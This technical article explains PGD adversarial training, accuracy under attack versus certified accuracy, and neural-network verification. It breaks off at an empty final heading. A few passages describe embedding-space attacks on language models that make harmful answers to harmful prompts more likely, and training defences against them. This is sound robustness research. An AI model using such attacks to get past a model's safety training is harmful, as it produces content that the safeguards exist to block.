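# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent: how it works, what it certifies, and what it costs for large language models

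## Adversarial examples, robust accuracy and certificates

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool. At each training step, an attack alters the inputs to increase the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered inputs with the correct answers. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that increase the error and, after each one, brings the input back within a fixed limit on the total change. Researchers developed adversarial training on image classifiers and later applied it to large language models. Adversarial training does not prove that a network cannot be fooled, which requires different methods and is measured separately.

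### How a small change fools a classifier

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of numbers, and gives a score to each possible label. The loss, written L(θ, x, y), is a single number that measures how badly a network with weights θ does on an input x whose correct label is y. It is near zero when the scores strongly favor the correct label and large when they strongly favor a wrong one. A gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall with each number being varied.

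Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to change the pixels and increase the loss. *Adversarial Robustness*, a set of tutorial slides by Mądry and Kolter, gives a well-known example. A network labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. The attacker then adds a faint pattern that looks like noise but is computed from the gradient and multiplied by 0.005. The network now labels the image "airliner" with 99% confidence, although a person sees no difference.

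A linear model is enough to show why the direction of a change to the input matters so much. The lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) use a model whose score is the sum of each input number times its weight. If the attacker may change every input number by at most ε, the strongest attack changes each one by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This shifts the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with weights of size 0.1 and an ε of about 0.03, the score moves by 9.6. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by less than 0.2. Deep networks are not linear, but many of them are piecewise linear, and one hypothesis in the notes is that their failures also come from many tiny changes adding up.

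An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, within stated limits, so that a model gets it wrong. The US standards institute NIST (2025) credits the term to Szegedy and colleagues, who found such inputs for deep networks in 2013. Researchers had shown as early as 2004 how to fool the linear classifiers in spam filters.

### What the attacker may change

The words "within stated limits" matter, because an attacker who may change anything can simply replace the pig with a real airliner. The perturbation set is the collection of all alterations that the attacker may make to one input. For images it is usually a ball around the original, and its radius is ε. Two kinds of ball are common:

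- In the ℓ∞ ball (say "ell-infinity"), every single number in the input may move by up to ε. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an ε of 8/255 lets each value move by eight steps.
- In the ℓ2 ball, the limit falls on the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change: square every individual change, add them up, take the root, and the result must not exceed ε. The attacker can spend that allowance on a few pixels or spread it thinly.

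The size of change that ε allows depends on the norm used to measure it. Changing all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of size 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, but its Euclidean length is about 1.74, more than fifty times larger.

Neither ball matches people's judgment of which images look the same. A slight rotation leaves a picture looking the same but can move it far outside both balls. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* describes the set of images that a person would consider "reasonably the same" as extremely hard to characterize. The balls are convenient because they are easy to define and search. Each robustness figure below applies only to the set chosen for it.

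Before a language model reads text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary has 32,000 entries in Meta's Llama 2 and 201,088 in OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to a table in *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026). Each token has an embedding, a vector that the network reads in the token's place. The embeddings form a matrix with one row per token. In Pythia-70m, a small research model, this matrix has 50,304 rows of 512 numbers each, according to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026).

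Continuous adversarial training applies an image-style attack to token embeddings, which are vectors, by searching within a ball around each one. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a version in which the attack adds a separate perturbation to the embedding of every token in a harmful prompt. Each perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most ε, and the attack looks for the combination that makes the harmful answer most likely.

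A user of a deployed model sends text, which is converted into tokens, and each token selects one row of the embedding matrix. With fifty thousand tokens in a 512-dimensional space, nearly every vector in an embedding ball corresponds to no token, so the user cannot send it. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can feed in any vector. The number of possible texts is finite but too large to check exhaustively, since ten tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary make about 10⁴⁵ sequences.

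Researchers who train in embedding space disagree about how much this mismatch matters. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) acknowledges that a point in an ℓ∞ ball around a text's embedding need not correspond to any feasible text, but trains on such points anyway, on the hypothesis that they still give a useful signal. *SecPO* (2026) tested six configurations of embedding attacks, and none beat training on fixed text attacks. It used text attacks for the rest of the work, partly because real attackers supply text.

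### Three accuracies and the order they come in

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share it still gets right after a specific attack has searched the perturbation set around each input. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that the model's answer is correct for every input in the perturbation set. The verifier does this by bounding the model's output over the whole set at once.

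Behind the last two stands a quantity that is rarely possible to measure. True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right at every point of the perturbation set. For the same model, test inputs and perturbation set, the order is always

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The two inequalities hold for different reasons. If PGD finds an altered pig image in the set and the network labels it "airliner", the network is not robust on the original image. If PGD finds no such example, the search may have missed one, so the share of images on which the attack fails is either right or too high. A verifier errs in the opposite direction. It passes an image only if the right label wins even under the most pessimistic values that its bounds allow. Those bounds are usually looser than the truth, so some robust images fail the check, but no fragile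 image passes it. The share that passes is either right or too low.

Upper and lower bounds swap when the quantity is loss or error instead of accuracy. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes the loss at the point PGD finds as a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the loss computed from a verifier's bounds as an upper bound. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) also describes attacks as giving lower bounds on robust error, but warns that these may substantially underestimate it.

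When a network is easy to verify, the attack's upper bound on robust accuracy and the verifier's lower bound can be close. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* trains a small network to read handwritten digits, using a verifier's bounds during training and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1. The network's clean accuracy is 94.85%. A 40-step PGD attack reduces that to 92.21%, and the verifier certifies 90.33%, so the true robust accuracy on those test images is known to within two points.

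Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) compared two ways of verifying the same digit classifier, whose robust accuracy could be at most 48%. A computationally intensive verifier certified 22% of the inputs. Running a less intensive verifier first, and the intensive one only on the remaining inputs, certified 36%, partly because the intensive verifier often failed to reach an answer in practice.

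Papers use different names for these measures, and the names can mislead, so it is safer to check how a paper obtained a figure than to trust its label. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, uses "natural" for clean accuracy and "adversarial" for accuracy under attack. Maleki and Adibi use "empirical robust accuracy" for the share of inputs that a verifier has proved robust, whereas most authors use "empirical" for results of attacks.

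### Two meanings of "guarantee"

PGD adversarial training is a way of training a network, while "certified" describes a property that a verifier has proved about a network, however it was trained. People often confuse the two, but the literature separates them. NIST lists adversarial training separately from formal verification and from randomized smoothing, a technique that certifies the answer a classifier gives most often under random noise. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) describes certified training, which aims to produce networks that are easy to verify, as a parallel line of work.

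The benchmark by Mao and colleagues shows that accuracy under attack and certified accuracy can differ widely. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a network trained with PGD had a clean accuracy of 88.67%, an accuracy under attack of 72.41% and a certified accuracy of about zero. The verifier certified none of the first ten images, given 1,000 seconds for each, but this failure to find a proof does not show that the network is weak.

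Some of the confusion goes back to the paper that made PGD training standard. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the problem as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where S is the perturbation set, δ is one allowed alteration and E is the average over the data. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the worst alteration, and the outer part is the trainer's problem of finding weights that do well even so. Mądry and colleagues wrote that a small value of this objective gives a "guarantee" that no allowed attack will fool the network. That is correct, and almost true by definition. If the largest loss in the set is small, then the loss is small everywhere in the set.

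But the guarantee depends on the true maximum of the loss, and PGD returns only the highest loss it happened to reach. The paper presents experimental evidence that the two are close. In runs of PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five example images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This suggests that attackers who use only gradients would do no better than PGD, although the paper notes that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. The guarantee also requires a small loss, which training did not achieve on harder data. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 46% of images correctly against the strongest attacks tested. The 2017 guarantee therefore describes what a near-perfect solution of the training problem would provide, and there was no proof that the trained networks had met it.

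A certificate is a stricter guarantee that, for one input and one network, no alteration in a given perturbation set changes the network's correct answer. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point to a practical way to distinguish a certificate from a reported accuracy under attack. A single counterexample inside the certified region refutes a certificate, but one more adversarial example does not refute a reported accuracy of 60%, since that figure already includes failures on 40% of the inputs.

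### An example with 100 images

Suppose someone tests a classifier on 100 images, with an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 around each. The numbers are invented, but the sample size is realistic. The experiments in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) verified 100 inputs per network, with five minutes for each check. The images in this example fall into four groups.

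| What happened to the image | Number of images |
|---|---|
| The network got it wrong with no alteration | 10 |
| The network got it right, but PGD found an alteration that fools it | 30 |
| PGD found nothing, and the verifier could not prove anything | 25 |
| The verifier proved that no allowed alteration changes the right answer | 35 |

Clean accuracy is 90%. It entitles the tester to say how the network does on images that nobody has tampered with, and nothing more.

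Accuracy under attack is 60%, counting the last two groups together. The tester can report that 60 images were still correctly labelled under this PGD attack with these settings, and that true robust accuracy on the 100 images is therefore at most 60%. The tester cannot claim that the network withstands every attack on those 60 images, because 25 of them have only been shown to survive this one.

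Certified accuracy is 35%, because the verifier proved for 35 of the 100 images that no alteration within 8/255 can change the model's correct answer. This guarantee also covers attacks that have not been invented yet. It does not extend to a radius of 9/255, to rotated copies, or to images the verifier has not checked.

True robust accuracy on this test set is between 35% and 60%. A stronger attack or a tighter verifier can narrow this range without any change to the network. If an attack breaks five of the 25 undecided images, the upper bound drops to 55%. If a verifier proves ten of the others robust, the lower bound rises to 45%.

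## Training a network against projected gradient descent, step by step

The min-max objective is to find weights θ that keep the loss low even at the worst alteration δ in the perturbation set S. In training, the loss is averaged over a finite set of examples. Each example has its own alteration, so the inner maximization splits into separate attacks, but all the examples share the weights. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this min-max form to work that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1939.

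Nobody can exactly solve the maximization over inputs or the minimization over weights for a deep network, because the loss has many local maxima in the inputs and many local minima in the weights. Training therefore alternates between a PGD attack on the inputs and one gradient step on the weights.

### The procedure

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, give the procedure for an ℓ∞ ball as pseudo-code. For each small batch of training examples it comes to this:

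1. Draw a random starting alteration δ for each example, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ. Keep only the sign of each entry, and add α times that sign to the matching entry of δ.
3. Project δ back into the perturbation set. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
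5. Hold δ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, and make an ordinary weight update with it.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε). Step 5 is θ ← θ − η∇θL(θ, x + δ, y), where η is the learning rate.

The altered image must also have valid pixel values, usually between 0 and 1, so the attack clips x + δ to that range. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that the order of the two clips makes no difference for the ℓ∞ ball. For an ℓ2 ball, the projection scales δ down until its length is at most ε, and the order does matter. Either order gives an allowed image, but not always the nearest one. In practice, clipping the pixels first gives a result much closer to the nearest allowed image.

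### An example with two numbers

A classifier reads two numbers, x₁ and x₂, computes the score x₁ − 2x₂, and answers "yes" when the score is positive. The input (0.6, 0.1) has the correct label "yes" and a score of 0.40. For this label, the score is also the margin in favor of the correct answer, and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). The attack has ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, and for simplicity it starts at the input. Lowering x₁ and raising x₂ both increase the loss, so every step moves x₁ down by 0.04 and x₂ up by 0.04.

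| Steps taken | Input | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.10) | 0.40 | 0.513 |
| 1 | (0.56, 0.14) | 0.28 | 0.563 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.18) | 0.16 | 0.616 |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.10 | 0.644 |

Without projection, the third step would have ended at (0.48, 0.22), which is 0.12 from the original in each coordinate. Clipping reduces both changes to 0.10, which puts the input at a corner of the allowed square. Any further step ends at the same corner. The classifier still outputs "yes" there. Because the score is linear, no point in the square can have a margin below 0.40 − 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.10, so in this case the attack has found the worst input in the square.

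The weight update then uses (0.50, 0.20) instead of the clean input. With a learning rate of 1, the weights move from (1, −2) to about (1.238, −1.905). At that corner, the margin rises from 0.10 to 0.24 and the loss falls from 0.644 to 0.581.

A single step of size ε, called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), would also have reached the corner. Haldar and Song (2023) show in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* that FGSM is the best possible ℓ∞ attack on linear and logistic regression. In a deep network, the signs of the gradient can change as the input changes, so several small steps usually reach a higher loss than one large step.

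### Why the update may hold the attack fixed

Step 5 treats δ as a constant, although the worst alteration depends on the weights and can shift when they change. A theorem that the mathematician John Danskin published in 1967 justifies this under certain conditions. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one example, that is, the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, that the gradient of the loss with respect to θ varies continuously with θ and δ, and that exactly one alteration δ* attains the maximum. Then

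∇φ(θ) = ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y).

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst input. A small change in the weights may move the worst input a little, but that movement has no first-order effect on the worst-case loss. In the two-number example, the worst input stays in the same corner when the weights change slightly.

Real training violates these conditions in several ways, and the lack of smoothness matters least. Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so the loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* sets out a more general form of the theorem that allows for kinks but still requires a true maximum of the inner problem.

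PGD may reach only a local maximum of the loss, and sometimes not even that. The same paper gives an example with a single weight θ = 1 and the loss max(θx′, 0)², where the clean input is 0 and the attacker may choose any x′ from −1 to 1. The loss is highest at x′ = 1. At x′ = 0 the gradient with respect to the input is zero, so an attack that starts at the clean input never moves. The gradient with respect to the weight is also zero there, so training stops, although a smaller weight would reduce the worst-case loss. A random start avoids this problem only when it is positive, because the loss is flat for negative inputs.

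Mądry and colleagues answer that a local peak is the true maximum within some smaller region S′ around it. The theorem then applies to S′, so the update makes progress against the attack PGD found, but it may not make progress against a worse alteration outside S′. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, acknowledge that the theorem "does not strictly apply" to an approximate attack and rely on good results in practice.

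Even with a perfect attack, a training step can raise the worst-case loss when several alterations tie for the worst. Mądry and colleagues had stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any one maximum lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, disproved this with a counterexample in which the step raises the loss, whatever the learning rate. To see how this can happen, suppose a model has two weights and two alterations tie, with loss gradients of (2, 1) and (−1, 1) with respect to the weights. A small step against (2, 1) lowers the loss for the first alteration but raises it for the second, so the maximum of the two goes up. Reducing only the second weight would have lowered both. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) gives the same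 warning for text classifiers.

Latorre and colleagues also proposed a remedy that looks for a direction lowering the loss for several strong attacks at once. Early in training, it made networks robust faster if they had smooth activations and no batch normalization (a layer that rescales signals using each batch's statistics). Plain PGD training still did better on the usual networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. The case for the standard update is therefore mostly experimental. In the 2017 runs, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily.

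### The 2017 experiments

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Radius ε | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Step size α | 0.01 | 2/255 |
| Attack steps K in training | 40 | 7 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Accuracy under the strongest attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest attack on the digits took 100 steps and restarted from 20 random points. On the CIFAR-10 photographs it took 20 steps. Without adversarial training, the digit network classified 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% after a single FGSM step. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network fell from 95.2% to 3.5% under the 20-step attack. Adversarial training greatly improved accuracy under attack, but on the photographs it remained well below accuracy on clean images.

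The digit network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to see what it had learned. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters acted as thresholds, so small changes to dark pixels did not affect their output. When the researchers built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test image.

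They also used the 100,000 PGD runs around each of five images to see where the loss peaks lie. The runs around each image had ended at similar losses, but the peaks they reached were far apart, at about the distance expected between two random points in the ball. Along the straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped but stayed well above the loss at a random point. An attack from one random start can thus end in any of many places with nearly the same loss, which supports running a single attack per image in training.

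The 2017 figures are no longer the method's best results. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) includes a benchmark table in which a standard 18-layer network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 reaches 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used suite of strong attacks. Averaging the weights over the course of training raises this to 50.5%.

### Choosing the settings

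The radius ε determines which alterations the network learns to resist. Mądry and colleagues' networks did as well or better at radii smaller than the one used in training, but the digit network's accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3. Too large a radius makes the task meaningless, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform gray. Even well below that point, a larger ε tends to reduce accuracy on unaltered images. It may also be unnecessary to use the same ε for every training image. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Alignment* that varying the size of the perturbation for training images near a decision boundary barely changed robustness.

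The step size α and the number of steps K must be chosen together. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so each pixel moves by exactly α per step, whatever the gradient's scale. An attack that starts at the clean image needs K × α to be at least ε, or it cannot reach the edge of the ball. Both 2017 settings exceed this minimum, with 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 for a radius of 0.3, and 7 × 2/255 = 14/255 for a radius of 8/255. Large steps are poor at finding a peak in the loss inside the ball, because they jump over it.

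More steps find worse inputs, with diminishing returns. The trained CIFAR-10 network got 56.1% right under one FGSM step, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under 20. But each attack step during training requires another forward and backward pass through the network, and Mądry and colleagues saw the loss level off after a small number of steps. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) gives some theoretical support for this by proving that, for a wide two-layer network and a small ℓ2 ball, the attack gets close to a local maximum of the loss in a number of steps that grows only polynomially. The proof assumes random initial weights, so it covers only the beginning of training.

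A random start keeps the attack from beginning at the same, possibly flat, point in every epoch (one pass through the training data). Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several starts per image during training, because each image gets a new one in the next epoch. But restarts matter in testing, where increasing them from one to 20 lowered the digit network's accuracy under a 40-step attack from 93.2% to 90.4%.

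Robust networks also have to be larger. A robust classifier has to separate the whole boxes around the data points, not just the points themselves, which can require a much more complicated boundary. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and its accuracy under the 20-step attack from 43.7% to 45.8%. With ordinary training, the extra width raised clean accuracy only from 92.7% to 95.2%.

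### Networks that predict one class, and networks that read the attack

PGD training can fail to produce a working classifier if the network is too small. Mądry and colleagues saw this with networks for classifying digits whose two convolutional layers had only a few filters each. Ordinary training made these networks accurate, but PGD training made them predict the same class for every image. When this happens, accuracy on unperturbed images stays at chance level, about 10% for ten equally common classes. The direct remedy is to use a larger network.

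Label leaking, which affects training on FGSM examples, is harder to notice because it makes accuracy under attack look too good. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way correctly classified 90.3% of clean images, 95.1% of FGSM-altered images and 0.0% of PGD-altered ones. Accuracy can be higher on FGSM-altered images than on clean ones because the label helps determine the pattern that FGSM adds, and one-step patterns vary so little that a network can learn to recognize them. The warning sign is higher accuracy under the training attack than on clean images, and testing with a multi-step attack confirms the problem.

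### Sudden collapse in one-step training

FGSM training is attractive because it replaces K attack steps with one, and Wong and colleagues showed that it can work. They named its most common failure catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. Their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, tested against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, show how much the outcome depends on where the training attack starts and on its step size.

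| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

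Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, since two of the three highest values in the table belong to collapsed networks. Wong and colleagues detected it by measuring PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images during training, and stopped when that accuracy fell.

They suggested that a random start helps because the network then sees alterations throughout the ball. A full step from the clean image changes nearly every pixel by exactly ε, and a step of 2ε from anywhere also ends on the edge. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) argue instead that a random start helps by making the final alteration shorter on average. Over a shorter distance the loss is closer to linear, so one gradient step finds a better attack. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports a result consistent with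 this explanation. FGSM training with a step of only 4/255 does not collapse, even though such short steps don't make the alterations more varied.

Random starts do not remove the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that they fail at larger radii. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), Jia, Zhang and colleagues found that a random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70, so a short training run can end before it happens. Multi-step training can also collapse, though *SORA* (2026) describes this as more common with one step.

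Pan recorded the collapse by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two neighboring checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The training attack and a PGD attack had pointed in similar directions, but their directions became unrelated. From then on, the one-step attack did almost nothing, so the network was effectively training on clean images. Accuracy under a three-step PGD test rose to 86% as robustness disappeared, so monitoring one-step training requires a test with more than three steps. The network tended to lose robustness first on images it had classified correctly by only a narrow margin.

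To find out why training does not reverse the collapse, Pan measured the network along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5% along this line, but accuracy under PGD fell by about 70% of its starting value. Because the training loss hardly changes between the two, minimizing it does not move the weights back toward the robust average.

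Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. Half of the runs of Pan's one-step method collapsed without this rule, but none of the four runs with it did. Those four averaged 50.5% under AutoAttack, level with PGD training that uses weight averaging. The evidence is thin, because the rule triggered a reset in only one of the four runs, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The result is also sensitive to when the reset happens. With a ten-point threshold, it came one epoch later and the run ended at 7.9%. The rule does not work for plain FGSM training, where the running average also drifts.

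*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) uses less compute by changing the attack itself. Its method adapts the norm of a one-step attack during training, and it avoided the collapse in every setting tested at ε = 8/255. With a noisy start and an added consistency term, it reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. One-step training therefore nearly matches PGD training on this benchmark, but only when it includes a specific protection against collapse.

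### Robust overfitting

Networks trained with PGD can gradually become less robust on test images if training continues too long. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least do not get worse, however long they train. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, accuracy under attack fell from 37.3% to 14.5% with a radius of 4/255.

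The training log therefore doesn't reveal the problem, which appears only when the network is attacked on images it has not trained on. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them regularly during training, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. This method, called early stopping, recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. The chosen version reached 53.1% on the test set under attack, compared with 53.3% for the best version from any point in the run. Penalties on large weights and two common ways of altering training images did no better than early stopping. Larger networks were more robust overall, but they also lost accuracy when trained for too long.

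The finding also changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress. The TRADES paper had reported 56.6% accuracy under attack, a clear improvement over PGD training, for a later method that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% with plain PGD training by choosing the best checkpoint, using the same kind of network and the same attack. They chose the checkpoint on the test set and found that the TRADES checkpoint had been chosen the same way, so the comparison is fair even if both figures are slightly inflated.

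*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proposes the same mechanism for both the gradual decline and the sudden collapse. Early in training, a network relies partly on features that several classes share, and it later loses them. These features had almost completely disappeared after a catastrophic collapse. The measurements compare a few checkpoints, so they show that the network loses shared features and robustness together, but not that one loss causes the other.

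More data helps against the gradual decline. Rice and colleagues combined early stopping with 500,000 extra images that an ordinary classifier had labelled, which raised accuracy under attack to 59.8%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added 20 million artificial images from a generative model. This moved the point at which the network performed best from around epoch 86 of 400 to the end of training, and early stopping made little difference. Short runs on so much data ended before the network had learned all it could.

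## Why a model that survives the attack has not been proved robust

PGD follows the slope of the loss from its starting point, so it finds only the failures that the slope leads to. It can miss a failure even in a network with a single input.

### A failure that the gradient does not lead to

Suppose the margin in favor of the correct label is

m(x) = 0.5 − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5).

The clean input is 0 and ε is 1, so the attacker may choose any x from −1 to 1. At x = 0 the ReLU outputs zero, the margin is 0.5 and the network answers correctly. The gradient there is also zero, because a small change to x leaves the ReLU's output at zero. PGD started at 0 therefore never moves, and a tester would count this input as having survived the attack. But at x = 1 the margin is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, so the network is wrong. It is wrong for every x above 0.75, which is an eighth of the allowed range.

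Random starts make the attack more likely to find the failure but don't guarantee it. The gradient is non-zero only when x is above 0.5, which is a quarter of the range. Runs that start there climb to x = 1 and find the failure, and the rest don't move. One uniform random start in four therefore succeeds, and ten independent starts all miss with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. Getting that below 1% takes 17 starts. The odds can be far worse with more inputs. If the margin changed only when ten different inputs all exceeded 0.5, about one random start in a million would land in the right region.

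Networks trained in the ordinary way are seldom this flat, and the 2017 experiments with 100,000 random starts found no hidden peaks. But designers can build such failures on purpose. VNN-COMP, the annual contest for verification software, includes a set of problems with counterexamples hidden where PGD is unlikely to find them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that these problems are meant to catch verifiers that wrongly declare a network safe.

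### Interval bound propagation

The simplest verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP), which starts with a lower and an upper bound on each input number and uses each layer's bounds to compute the next layer's. To get the lower bound of a weighted sum, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower bound of its input and each negative weight by the upper bound, and it does the reverse to get the upper bound. For a ReLU, it replaces any negative bound with zero. If the lower bound on the final margin is above zero, no input in the set can change the answer.

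On the one-input network, the calculation runs as follows:

| Quantity | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| x | −1 | 1 |
| x − 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 |
| −2 · ReLU(x − 0.5) | −1 | 0 |
| Margin | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The lower bound is negative, so IBP correctly does not certify the input. With ε = 0.6, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.3, and IBP certifies the input. The flat region that stopped PGD does not affect IBP, because IBP uses no gradients.

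A network with the margin 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is never wrong, because the two ReLU terms cancel and the margin is 0.5 for every x. With ε = 1 around x = 0, IBP bounds each ReLU between 0 and 1, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. The margin could only reach −0.5 if the first ReLU output 0 while the second output 1, which cannot happen because both receive the same x. IBP tracks the range of each number but ignores how the numbers depend on each other. Mao and colleagues note that the resulting error grows exponentially with the number of layers.

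Only the second network is robust, but PGD started at 0 passes both and IBP certifies neither. Telling them apart takes a better attack or a verifier that uses more compute.

### Splitting the problem into cases

A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time, either with a proof or with a counterexample. Most of them use branch and bound:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole perturbation set. If it is positive, stop with a proof.
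2. Otherwise, pick a ReLU whose input could be negative or positive, and split the set into those two cases. In one case the ReLU outputs zero, and in the other it passes its input through unchanged.
3. Compute new bounds for each case. Drop the cases where the lower bound is now positive, and split the others again.
4. Stop with a counterexample if any case turns up an actual input with a negative margin.

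One split, at x = 0, is enough to verify the network that IBP could not. For x below zero, both ReLUs output zero and the margin is 0.5. For x above zero, both output x, and a verifier that writes the margin as a formula in x gets 0.5 + x − x = 0.5. On the first network, the split is at x = 0.5. Below it, the margin is 0.5. Above it, the margin is 1.5 − 2x, which falls to −0.5 at x = 1, so that input is a counterexample.

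Each further split can double the number of cases, so a network with 100 undecided ReLUs can have up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. Good bounds remove most cases early, but nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time on every network. This is because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts, meaning it belongs to a large class of problems that are equally hard in the worst case. For example, one set of problems in VNN-COMP turns logical formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables into small ReLU networks, so that a counterexample exists exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every such formula.

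*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says that worst-case verification time depends on the number of non-linear units, and that networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice. The number of undecided ReLUs affects the difficulty more than the function the network computes. Another VNN-COMP problem set contains existing networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more undecided ReLUs, which makes them harder to verify. A larger ε also leaves more ReLUs undecided, so proofs become harder as the perturbation set grows.

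### How long the proofs take

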